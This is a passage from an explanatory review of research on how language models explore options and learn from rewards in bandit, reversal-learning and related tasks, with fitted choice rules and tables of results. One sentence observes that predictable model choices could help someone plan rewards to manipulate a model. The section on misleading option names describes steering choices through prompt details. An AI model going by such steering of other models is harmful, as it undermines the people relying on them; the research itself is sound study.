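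A harder version added numbers on a screen that affected each button's reward. The model saw the numbers and rewards from earlier rounds and had to choose a button for a new set of numbers. With two buttons and two numbers, GPT-5 models generally beat GPT-4 models of similar size. Linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation between the numbers and the rewards, was the upper limit on performance here because the true relation was a straight line. But regression also beat GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o on a text-based version with a more complicated relation, even though regression found the best action only 70% of the time.

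Outside help also improved results here. A code interpreter let GPT-4 overtake GPT-5.2 on the small numerical task, but the experiment took more than six hours and cost about $70, compared with under five minutes and a few dollars without it. When a record of 4,000 rounds was too long for the prompt, a program could select or average the most relevant rounds, and GPT-4 then chose correctly in about 80 to 90% of cases. On a task with five buttons and five numbers, the best such summary brought GPT-4o to only about 60%.

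In the exploration tests, a model suggested a short list of options, and UCB then chose from that list for 1,000 rounds. In one test, the model picked ten of 1,682 films, and the rewards came from a user's ratings. Mistral-7B's lists earned 735 on average and Qwen-2.5's earned 672, compared with 570 for random lists. In another test, GPT-4o read a paper's abstract and suggested titles for it. Titles closer in meaning to the real one earned higher rewards. Five suggestions for papers on relativity averaged 0.68, compared with 0.40 for titles that a matching program picked from other papers.

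These models made good suggestions without any record of rewards for the task, because they had learned about films and papers in training. A model with this ability could still ignore an unlabeled button it had never pressed, so the two sets of results are consistent. Newer models choose well when they have a simple and complete record, and the main difficulty in bandit tasks is getting such a record.

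### Random and directed exploration

A chooser can pick an option that looks worse for two reasons. It may choose somewhat at random, or it may favor options it knows little about. Psychologists call these random and directed exploration. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (a different group from the one behind *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*), separated the two by fitting an extended softmax rule to the choices of models and people:

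P(option k) ∝ exp(β[Q_k + φS_k + ρR_k])

Q_k is the estimated value of option k, S_k is the uncertainty of that estimate, and R_k is 1 if option k was the previous choice and 0 otherwise. A low β means more random exploration, a high φ means more directed exploration, and a high ρ means more repetition. If φ is negative, the chooser avoids uncertain options.

Suppose X has an estimated value of 50 with an uncertainty of 2, and Y has an estimated value of 48 with an uncertainty of 10. With β = 0.17 and no other influences, the chance of choosing Y is 42%, and it would be the same if Y's uncertainty were also 2. Adding an uncertainty bonus with φ = 0.88 raises the chance to 70%. If X was also the previous choice and ρ = 5.4, the chance falls to 48%. These settings are close to the averages that Zhang and colleagues estimated for people in the harder of their two tasks.

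The easier task had two options with fixed average payoffs and lasted ten rounds. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 showed more random and less directed exploration than people. Asking them to write out their reasoning increased directed exploration and reduced random exploration. More reasoning had the same effect on o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, and raised its directed exploration above the human level. Changing the sampling temperature had no consistent effect on the models' strategies.

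These differences barely showed up in regret. After ten rounds, the gaps in regret between models, people and standard algorithms were equivalent to about one bad choice. In a 300-round version, the models that reasoned most had regret close to UCB's.

The harder task had four options whose average rewards drifted over 300 rounds, so an option that once gave low rewards could become the best. Written reasoning raised φ for most of the models, but it did not produce effective directed exploration. φ stayed negative for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, meaning they tended to avoid the options they knew least about. People had the lowest regret, and reasoning brought the models closer to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did better than the standard algorithms, but these are a weak benchmark because they were built for rewards that don't change.

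Zhang and colleagues also estimated how quickly each model reduced its exploration as it gained experience. In their formula, the random variation in an option's score after k visits is proportional to 1/(k + 1)^α, and α = 0.5 is the best rate in the long run. For GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, α was close to 0, so their choices hardly became less random. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's α from 0.29 to 0.39. For o3-mini, α was above 0.5, so it settled on an option too early. More reasoning can therefore improve a model's exploration at the start of a game without making it explore for long enough.

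### Models from 2025 and 2026

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to test whether written reasoning helps a model decide what to try or only helps it interpret the results. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red 50% of the time. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, without any rewards, and then names the button that favors red. The researchers scored the presses by calculating how often a perfect reasoner would find the right button from that player's results. They attributed the player's remaining errors to inference.

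Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. Several models matched or beat people at inference, but every model sampled worse than people. People and the best model, GPT-5 mini, each won about 61% of games, while perfect play would win 68%.

Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence, so the results it gathered were of little use. Greedy choices did not cause this poor exploration, because the best press in this game is always the greedy one, the available button that currently seems most likely to favor red.

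Other tests did find early commitment. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three search tasks with exact feedback. In one, the model explored a tree of hidden rewards in which some branches started well and then stalled, while others started low but led to the best rewards. With 36 queries, GPT-5 found 58% of the best possible reward. A short program that picked branches partly at random, favoring those with higher rewards so far, found 94%. With 60 queries, GPT-5 reached 77% and the program 97%.

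More capable models did not always do better in that task. The small Qwen3-4B reached 95% with 60 queries, and a medium amount of reasoning lowered GPT-5 mini's result with 36 queries from 67% to 53%. The researchers designed both the traps and the programs, so the comparison somewhat favors the programs. Still, the models had an exact description of each task and were told to maximize the reward.

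Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, ran a test closer to the two-planet game. GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B each had to send arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, one of which answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The prompt gave each agent's past results and the number of questions it had received. In 30 games of 50 rounds, all three models tended to send nearly all the questions to one agent, in many games the worse one. UCB chose the better agent more consistently.

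Some wrong final choices are unavoidable with a gap this small. Even a model that sent 25 questions to each agent and then compared the results would pick the wrong one about a quarter of the time. But the models settled on one agent within the first few rounds, which is stronger evidence of poor exploration. They did this even with counts and past results in the prompt, so a summary alone does not solve the problem.

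AI agents can also settle on an approach too early in much larger tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that chose a research approach too quickly in trial runs. The researchers then required 48 hours of exploration before an agent could start writing its paper, unless a second agent judged the exploration sufficient. The agents still committed to unpromising approaches too soon.

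No published bandit experiment appears to cover the strongest models available in December 2026. The nearest evidence on recent large models comes from *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), which simulated a laboratory that allowed 60 measurements. A model could use each measurement to test a new candidate or to retest an earlier one, which was useful because each reading contained some random error. At the end, the model had to name one candidate and, unlike in a bandit task, was scored only on that candidate's true value.

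The table compares five models with two simple programs. One program tried small changes to its best candidate, and the other also used its own readings to estimate which changes were likely to help. The first set of candidates was artificial, with a starting value of 6.87 and a best value of 8.76. The second set used real measurements of the protein GB1 and had the same best value.

| Chooser | Repeat tests, artificial | Final value, artificial | Repeat tests, GB1 | Final value, GB1 |
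|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Program making small changes | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |
| Program with estimates | 38% | 7.93 | 23% | 5.61 |

On the artificial set, the models' final values were nearly equal, although their shares of repeat tests ranged from 14% to 94%. Their results differed much more on the real protein data. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as the better program, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tested an average of only 3.9 different candidates in the whole experiment and DeepSeek V3.1 only 2.4. The first program had an advantage because Karim and Keon set its number of repeat tests afterwards to whatever worked best.

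Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 lost value mainly because they never measured better candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored the artificial set about as well as the first program, but it often chose its winner from a single lucky reading. Noise does not explain all the repeated tests. When Karim and Keon made every reading exact, the three models that repeated tests most often still used at least half of their tests on candidates they had already tested.

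A summary of past readings changed the models' share of repeat tests by at most five percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced that share in all three models. On GB1, the list also brought the final choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 most of the way up to the first program's level. Most candidates in this simulation don't work, and the program rejected orders for them, so a model without the list had to guess which new ones were worth ordering. In an ordinary bandit task, the prompt already names every option, so Gemma must have left buttons untried for some other reason.

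## What rule links a reward to the next choice, and how predictable is it?

Language models often settle on one option early in a bandit task. Whether someone could predict that option, or change it with rewards, depends on how much a single result affects the next choice. Wang and colleagues measured this in the two-planet game with DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. The models answered with a single letter, so they could not write out any reasoning.

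### Two switches in a hundred trials

The researchers ran each model 200 times in every condition, with 100 trials per run. The two planets gave rewards either equally often (25% each) or unequally (75% for X and 25% for Y). The table gives the results at the least random setting. A run counts as one-sided if at least 80% of the trips went to the same planet.

| | DeepSeek | Gemini-2.5 | GPT-4.1 |
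|---|---|---|---|
| Equal planets: switched after a loss | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Equal planets: one-sided runs | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| Unequal planets: switched after a loss | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| Unequal planets: trips to the better planet | 95% | 98% | 96% |

After a reward, the models almost never switched. A run on the equal planets has about 75 losses, so switching after 3% of them means about two switches in the whole game. GPT-4.1 made about seven. After the opening trials, DeepSeek and Gemini visited only one planet in 62–67% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 33–43%.

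This behavior doesn't show in the averages. At a sampling temperature of 1, DeepSeek made on average half of its trips to each of the equal planets, X and Y, as people did in an earlier experiment. But the standard deviation between runs was 45 percentage points for DeepSeek and 18 for people. The highest possible value is 50, which occurs when half of the runs go entirely to X and the other half entirely to Y. DeepSeek's even average came from combining very uneven runs.

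### Why a higher temperature did not help

Wang and colleagues also tested whether more random output would make the models explore, by varying the sampling temperature and top-p. A top-p of 0.5 limits the model to the smallest set of most likely answers whose probabilities add up to at least 50%. If X alone has more than half of the probability, it is the only answer left and the temperature can't affect the choice. Two of the four settings combined this limit with temperatures of 0 and 1, so they probably tested nearly the same thing. The other two used temperatures of 1 and 2 without the limit.

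At a temperature of 2, DeepSeek's runs on the equal planets still had a standard deviation of 37 points, twice that of people. The higher temperature made it switch planets more often, even after rewards, where it now switched 9% of the time.

Gemini changed the most. On the unequal planets, it switched after 51% of losses and 32% of rewards. Its share of trips to the better planet fell from 98% to 65%, and its rewards fell from 74 to 50 per run. Wang and colleagues blame the drop in rewards on invalid answers, but these were about 2% of the total and could explain a loss of only about two rewards per run. The extra trips to Y, the worse planet, account for about two thirds of the drop.

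Temperature adds the same kind of randomness at every point in the game. Suppose a model gives X a probability of 98% and Y a probability of 2%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds, which fall from 49:1 to 7:1, so Y's chance rises to 12.5%. The effect is the same on trial 5 and trial 90, whether the record shows forty choices of Y or none. Useful exploration would try Y mostly near the start, when the record has the least information about it, and then stop.

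### Testing the fitted rule

Wang and colleagues fitted the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with a softmax choice function, to these choices. Typical learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22 on the equal planets and between 0.17 and 0.33 on the unequal ones. The inverse temperature β was almost exactly 5 in every condition except Gemini at a temperature of 2 on the unequal planets, where it was 0.93. They conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically.

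The β value of 5 is hardly an estimate, because 5 was the highest value the researchers allowed. In their results they treat it as a real property of the models, but at the end of the paper they leave open whether the rule has the wrong form and suggest adding perseveration to it.

A short calculation supports that doubt. With a learning rate of 0.15, a β of 5, and a reward counted as 1 and an empty trip as 0, X's value after a first reward on X is 0.15. The rule then gives a 68% chance of returning, but the models returned after almost every reward. The paper doesn't state how it codes a reward. If it used 100, each rare switch would count so heavily against a high β that the fit would probably not have ended at the limit.

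The mismatch continues later in the run. If a model has stayed on one of the equal planets, that planet's value is around 0.25, and the rule predicts a switch after about 26% of losses, but DeepSeek and Gemini switched after 3%. The mismatch disappears on the unequal planets because X's value rises to about 0.75, where the rule predicts a return 98% of the time.

A separate habit of repeating the last choice, whatever it earned, could explain the difference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) models such a habit by adding a fitted amount b to the score of the previous action. With b = 2.5, the rule above predicts that a model repeats its choice after 97% of losses and 99% of rewards, which is close to what DeepSeek and Gemini did.

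But a constant habit of this kind doesn't explain why at least 95% of DeepSeek's and Gemini's runs were one-sided. It would spread the two switches over the whole run, and by a rough calculation fewer than half of the runs would then be one-sided. Most of the switches must therefore have come near the start.

The careless explorer from the previous section, which stays for good on the first planet that gives it coins, behaves much like the models. On the equal planets, it would settle on X in 57% of runs and switch after 4% of losses. At the less random settings, the models made 50–61% of their trips to X. The match isn't perfect, because DeepSeek and Gemini still switched at least once after the opening trials in about a third of their runs.

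A β far above 5 would act much like the careless explorer's rule. Before the first reward, both planets have a value of zero and are equally likely to be chosen, but afterwards even a small difference in value decides the choice. A habit that grows with repetition, like the choice kernel, could also produce early switching followed by none. A long series of losses on one planet would help separate these explanations, because the losses lower the chosen planet's value while the repeated choices strengthen the habit.

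Other studies disagree about whether language models have a habit of repeating choices. Zhang and colleagues fitted a choice rule that includes a bonus for repeating a choice. In their two-option task, this bonus was smaller for models that answered without reasoning than for people. With four options, there was no consistent pattern. In Guiomar and colleagues' button game, the fitted tendency to repeat was largest in several of the weakest models and usually fell when models reasoned at length.

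A fitted bonus for repeating a choice is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues fitted their rule to choices by UCB, Thompson sampling and an algorithm that is greedy apart from occasional random choices. The fit gave all three a tendency to repeat, although none has one built in. They repeat choices because the same option keeps looking best.

### When the better planet changes

The two-planet game never changes, so it doesn't test whether a model would leave a planet that had stopped paying. The same team (Wang, Ward and Zhang) tested this in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, published in April 2026. They had DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 choose between planets E and V, where every trip won or lost 100 coins, and warned them in the prompt that the better planet might change several times.

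The game had three hidden states. In the first, trips to planet E won 80% of the time and trips to planet V won 20%. In the second, trips to either planet won 50% of the time. In the third, E's rate was 20% and V's was 80%. The state changed once at least seven of the last ten choices had gone to a target planet, or after 16 trials if that didn't happen. The target was the better planet or, in the 50/50 state, the one that had been worse in the previous state. The fixed schedule repeated the states in this order, while the random schedule switched to either of the other two with equal probability.

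Each model played 200 runs of 250 trials on each schedule. In the table, perseveration is the average number of consecutive trips to the old best planet after a change. Regret is the expected coins lost over up to 20 trials after each change. The human figures come from an earlier experiment, so they are only a rough comparison.

| Chooser | Schedule | Switched after a loss | Perseveration | Regret | Wins |
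|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | fixed | 4% | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | random | 4% | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | fixed | 24% | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | random | 21% | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | fixed | 24% | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | random | 21% | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
| Humans | – | 50% | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-5.2 all repeated their choice after more than 93% of wins. They differed much more after losses. DeepSeek switched after only 4% of them, while Gemini and GPT-5.2 switched more often, but still less than half as often as people.

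The number of wins is a poor guide to how well a model adapted. Flipping a coin on every trial would give 125 wins on average, because the two planets' chances of a win average 50% in each state. On the fixed schedule, Gemini matched that average and GPT-5.2 fell slightly below it. Good choices bring the next change of state sooner, which limits how often a good player can win.

Insensitivity to losses can't fully explain DeepSeek's 84 wins, because even a player who always chose the same planet would average more than 100. DeepSeek must also have tended to choose whichever planet was worse at the time.

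Wang and colleagues conclude that the random schedule made all three models more persistent, even though the models' regret fell. Part of this result may come from how the paper counts perseveration. On the random schedule, the 50/50 state can lead back to the state before it, which makes the old best planet the best again, so staying there is correct. By the paper's definition, about a quarter of the counted cases are like this. They would raise perseveration and lower regret even if the model behaved identically on both schedules. The count also appears to run past the next change, since DeepSeek's averages of 20 and 27 trials exceed the 16 trials a state can last.

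The researchers then fitted a Rescorla-Wagner rule with separate learning rates for wins, counted as +1, and losses, counted as −1. On the fixed schedule, DeepSeek's learning rate was 0.421 for wins and 0.026 for losses, with a β of 3.34. If values start at zero, a win on E raises E's value to 0.421 and the chance of returning to 80%. A loss on the next trip lowers the value by 0.026 × 1.421, to 0.384, and the chance of returning to 78%.

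For people, the rates were 0.935 and 0.755, with a β of 1.33. The win raises E's value to 0.935 and the chance of choosing E again to 78%, about the same as for DeepSeek. The loss then lowers the value to −0.526 and the chance to 33%. The table shows the same calculation for all four choosers.

| Chooser (models on the fixed schedule) | Learning rate, wins | Learning rate, losses | β | Returns after a win | Returns after a win, then a loss |
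|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 3.3 | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 5.9 | 77% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.25 | 0.26 | 7.4 | 86% | 36% |
| Humans | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.3 | 78% | 33% |

DeepSeek and Gemini can both look rigid, but for different reasons. After a single win, DeepSeek's fitted rule would need 14 losses in a row to make leaving more likely than staying. Gemini's would need only one, as would people's. But after three wins and a loss on a planet, Gemini returns to it 78% of the time, because its high β turns a small remaining advantage into a strong preference.

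These explanations depend on the rule the researchers chose to fit. They also fitted a version in which a result on one planet moves the other planet's value in the opposite direction. In this version, Gemini's learning rates on the fixed schedule were 0.37 for wins and 0.14 for losses, so they were no longer equal. DeepSeek's learning rate for wins on the random schedule rose from 0.14 to 0.52, and its β fell from 7.5 to 2.5, although both versions were fitted to the same choices. The only finding that appeared in both versions and on both schedules was DeepSeek's very low learning rate for losses, between 0.02 and 0.03.

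Wang and colleagues warn against interpreting the fitted numbers as psychological constants. They note that a high β may also reflect a habit of repeating choices, which neither version of the rule includes.

A model that noticed a pattern in how rewards change could do better than one that only reacted to each change. *Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two options, one of which always gave a reward and the other never did. In the easier version, the options swapped roles every two trials. Win-stay, lose-shift earns a reward on only half of these trials because it switches after a loss, while a player who spots the pattern can win every time. The 16 models, including o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, showed significant weaknesses in this kind of task.

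### Wins and losses in other tasks

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) found in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* that an older model, Claude v1.3, learned more from wins than from losses. In each of 50 runs, the model made 96 visits to four imaginary casinos, each with two slot machines that paid 50 cents or nothing. Its fitted learning rate was 0.87 for results better than expected and 0.10 for results worse than expected. At these rates, one win raises a machine's estimated value from 25 cents to 47, and it then takes six losses in a row to bring it back below 25.

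Two changes to the task altered this pattern. When the prompt also reported what the other machine would have paid, the model learned more from that machine's losses than from its wins. When the prompt said that someone else had played, the model learned about equally from wins and losses.

Schubert and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on such tasks. These networks earned more than Claude and showed the same three patterns, so uneven learning can be a good strategy on these tasks.

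A habit of repeating its own choices could also explain Claude's results. It would make the model stay with a machine after losing on it, and make good news about the other machine seem to have little effect. The habit wouldn't apply to machines that someone else had chosen. Schubert and colleagues accept that another process might produce the fitted rates.

Results were more favorable for five later models. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with 360 people on three psychology tasks. One was a version of the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw 80 times from four decks that give rewards and occasional penalties. Two decks are better in the long run. All five models chose these decks more often than people did, and four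 came close to standard bandit algorithms.

In another task, players had to match cards by color, shape or number without knowing which rule applied, and the rule changed after eight correct answers in a row. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people, and the other models did better. The researchers estimated how far each answer marked "incorrect" moved a player away from the rule they were using, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.92 for people and between 0.95 and 1.00 for the models. These results show no sign of the insensitivity to losses found in DeepSeek-V3.2.

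Two differences between the experiments probably matter. Li and colleagues asked for written reasoning before every choice, while the planet studies allowed only a one-letter answer. In the card task, "incorrect" also means that the card definitely did not match under the current rule, whereas a loss on a planet that wins 80% of the time may just be bad luck. A model can do well when feedback is certain and still give too little weight to a series of losses when feedback is noisy.

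Even the successful models behaved differently from people. The two good decks paid the same on average, but one had frequent small penalties and the other had rarer, larger ones. In the last ten rounds, people chose them 32% and 29% of the time. Claude took the deck with rare penalties 88% of the time, and o4-mini took the one with frequent penalties 80% of the time. The models also settled on one of the two equal planets. In the card task, every model except DeepSeek-R1 made more errors by sticking to an old rule than by choosing at random, while people did the reverse.

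### Predicting the next choice

On the equal planets, DeepSeek's eventual preference is hard to predict before a run, since about half of its trips went to each planet. After a few trials, its choices become very easy to predict. Going by switching rates at the least random setting, guessing that the model will repeat its last choice would be right about 98% of the time for DeepSeek and about 93% for GPT-4.1. On the unequal planets, guessing X for every trip before the run begins would be right at least 95% of the time.

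Early luck with rewards can have a lasting effect on the model's choices. At a temperature of 0, the same prompt nearly always gets the same answer, so most of the differences between runs must come from the rewards. Later choices are easy to predict, so a program that predicts them could help someone plan rewards to manipulate the model.

When a task has a clear best answer, runs of the same model also resemble each other more than people do. Li and colleagues' fits to the Iowa task include a parameter for how much of a deck's old value is kept each round. (They call it a learning rate, but it isn't comparable with the one in the Rescorla-Wagner rule.) The parameter's standard deviation was 0.13 between people and at most 0.02 between runs of any model. The fitting method pulls individual estimates toward the group average, which may exaggerate the similarity.

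In the two-planet study, Wang and colleagues checked the reliability of their run-level estimates with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when repeated measurements preserve the differences between runs and close to 0 when they don't. The learning rate was highly reliable. On the equal planets, the inverse temperature scored close to 0 because nearly every run was at the limit of 5, leaving almost no differences to preserve. High reliability means that the method gives similar numbers when repeated, which it would do even if the rule left out something important.

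Predictive accuracy has a similar weakness. Suppose one rule gives a 98% chance of repeating the last choice on every trial, and another gives 99.9% after a reward and 97% after a loss. Both rules predict a repeat every time, so they are equally accurate, but only the second gives rewards any effect. Scoring the predicted probabilities can distinguish the two rules, but it takes many trials. If the second rule were true, a run of 100 trials on the equal planets would on average favor it by less than 2 to 1. Nearly all the information about how rewards affect choices comes from the few trials on which the model switches.

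*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) compares two rules for predicting the choices of language-model agents that had to agree on a shared convention in groups. One rule was based on each agent's own payoffs and the other on what its partners had recently done. After the early rounds, both rules matched the agents' choices about equally often, but the partner-based rule assigned better probabilities to those choices. This suggests that the agents were responding less to their rewards than the payoff-based rule's accuracy implied.

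A harder test is to let a fitted rule play the game by itself. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) used a task in which one option was rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the rates swapping after 50 trials. They simulated players who followed a Rescorla-Wagner rule, then predicted their choices with a program that only repeated the last choice with a fixed probability. Its predictions were reasonably good because the players repeated most of their choices. When the program played by itself, it could not react to the swap.

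The same thing can happen to a much larger predictor, such as Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers trained on human choices from 160 experiments. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur predicted the simulated players better than the original Llama. But when each model played the game itself, Centaur adapted less to the swap than Llama, and in some runs it never changed its choice. A predictor is given the player's actual last choice before every guess, so it can follow a change in the player's behavior that it could not have made itself.

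Guiomar and colleagues ran more of these checks than the planet studies report. Their rule for the button game combines memory for evidence, fixed preferences and a tendency to repeat choices. On games left out of the fitting, it predicted choices better than simple choice frequencies did for all 38 choosers, most of which were language models in different settings. The researchers could also recover known parameter values from simulated choices. When they simulated whole games with the fitted rules, the losses from poor final answers correlated at 0.95 with those of the real choosers, and the losses from poor button choices at 0.75. These results support a rule for learning from evidence, but the game has no rewards, so they don't show how rewards affect choices.

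The researchers also looked for signs of the rule in the activations of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In one example game, the evidence favored button C until about round 11 and then button A. With a high reasoning setting, the activations moved from a pattern typical of choosing C to one typical of choosing A by round 14. With a low setting, they stayed near the C pattern to the end, as the fitted rule predicted. The researchers did not test whether changing the activations would change the choices, so the match does not establish that the model uses this rule to choose.

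## Which details besides the reward change how a model reacts to it?

The choice rules fitted to language models use only past choices and rewards, but a prompt also includes other details. Each option has a name and a place in a list, each reward is a number on some scale, and the history of choices and rewards can be presented in several forms. Someone who cannot change which option gives the most reward may still be able to change these details.

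### Names that promise a reward

In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung tested the effect of names with a very easy task. Three options always paid 75, 50 and 25, and a model had ten turns to earn as much as it could. The prompt listed how often the model had chosen each option and that option's average payout.

The options had one of four kinds of name. Rank labels were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". World-knowledge labels relied on facts, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" for a farmer choosing where to plant. Sentiment labels were words such as "fabulous" and "awful", and random strings such as "f4tjo5" served as a control. The helpful version gave the best option the most attractive name, and the misleading version swapped the names of the best and worst options. The researchers presented the game as a bandit problem, as a choice of fields and as a website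 recommending clothes.

The table shows regret after ten turns, where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. The first number in each cell is for helpful names and the second is for misleading ones. UCB scores 0.15 because trying each option once loses 25 + 50 = 75 out of a possible 500.

| Model and names | Bandit | Farm | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1 32B, rank | 0.04 / 0.79 | 0.03 / 0.91 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
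| OLMo-3.1 32B, world knowledge | – | 0.01 / 0.97 | 0.07 / 0.91 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B, sentiment | 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.43 / 0.55 | 0.10 / 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B, random strings | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B, rank | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.03 / 0.71 | 0.01 / 0.90 |
| Qwen3-32B, world knowledge | – | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.04 / 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B, sentiment | 0.09 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.29 | 0.10 / 0.34 |
| Qwen3-32B, random strings | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
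| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, rank | 0.13 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.17 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, world knowledge | – | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.07 / 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, sentiment | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, random strings | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In the clothing game with misleading rank labels, OLMo chose the option called "Highest" on every turn of all ten games, although it gave a reward of only 25 and both alternatives gave more. Trusting the label was not absurd, since nothing in OLMo's record ruled out 25 being the highest reward on offer, but trying another option would have risked at most one turn's reward.

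The names mainly affected which options the models tried. With misleading rank labels, OLMo tried between 1.0 and 1.5 of the three options on average, Qwen between 1.3 and 2.1, and Gemini nearly all of them. Gemini did badly only in the clothing game with world-knowledge names, where the misleading version made heavy parkas the best seller in warm weather. Austin and colleagues suggest that the other games were easy enough for Gemini to solve without prior knowledge. Gemini's reasoning also had no length limit, while OLMo and Qwen were limited to 150 tokens, about a hundred words, so the experiment can't show whether Gemini handled misleading names better because of the model itself or the extra reasoning.

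Each figure comes from only ten games, which is enough to distinguish 0.15 from 0.90 but not 0.29 from 0.34. Adding random variation to the rewards did not remove the pattern. OLMo and Qwen are mid-sized open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is a lightweight model, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

### Warnings about the names

Austin and colleagues also tried adding to the prompt either a warning that the names might be misleading or the same warning with an instruction to explore. The table shows regret when the names were misleading.

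| Model, game and names | No addition | Warning | Warning and instruction to explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, bandit, rank | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3, clothing, rank | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3, farm, world knowledge | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| OLMo, clothing, rank | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| OLMo, clothing, world knowledge | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Gemini, clothing, world knowledge | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

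The warning alone solved Gemini's problem, barely helped OLMo, and in one case came with higher regret for Qwen. Telling a model to explore worked more reliably, but it raises regret when the names are accurate. On the farm with helpful rank labels, Qwen's regret rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Because the model is told to explore, a good result also doesn't show that it can judge when exploring is worthwhile.

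### The same rewards below zero

Subtracting 100 from every reward turns 75, 50 and 25 into −25, −50 and −75, but the best option and the gaps between options stay the same. UCB would make the same choices, since every option's score falls by the same amount, but the language models' choices changed. The table shows regret with misleading rank labels in the bandit, farm and clothing games, in that order. It also includes two sets of rewards that are a hundred times smaller.

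| Rewards | OLMo | Qwen3 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75, 50, 25 | 0.79, 0.91, 1.00 | 0.79, 0.71, 0.90 | 0.27, 0.17, 0.22 |
| 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.54, 0.68, 0.95 | 0.42, 0.45, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.16, 0.15 |
| −0.25, −0.50, −0.75 | 0.23, 0.36, 0.47 | 0.16, 0.20, 0.16 | 0.19, 0.18, 0.16 |
| −25, −50, −75 | 0.28, 0.42, 0.38 | 0.17, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.18, 0.18, 0.15 |

With negative rewards, Qwen did about as well as UCB despite the false names. OLMo improved too, even when the names were random strings, where its regret fell from 0.29–0.47 to 0.14–0.27. Negative rewards therefore increase exploration in general, as well as reducing the names' influence on the model. When the names are accurate, negative rewards increase regret because the model leaves the best option to try worse ones. Qwen's regret with helpful rank labels rose from about zero to 0.15.

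To separate a reward's sign from its size, Austin and colleagues fixed the first choice on the option with the attractive name and reported a reward between −2 and 2, in steps of 0.1. They then checked whether the model switched on the next turn, with 20 runs per setting. OLMo and Qwen switched much more often when the reward was below zero, and the change at zero was sudden. Gemini showed this effect only in the clothing game with world-knowledge names. The reward's distance from zero had no clear effect on any model.

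The researchers explain this by proposing that a model judges a reward against a scale that was common in its training text. A simpler explanation comes from the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which gives an untried option a value of zero. Suppose A = 0.2 and β = 5, as in the earlier example, and there are three options. A first reward of 1 raises the chosen option's value to 0.2, so the chance of choosing it again is 58%. A reward of −1 lowers the value to −0.2 and the chance to 16%. But for rewards of 0.1 and −0.1 the chances are 36% and 31%, so the rule predicts a gradual change. A sudden change would require a much higher β.

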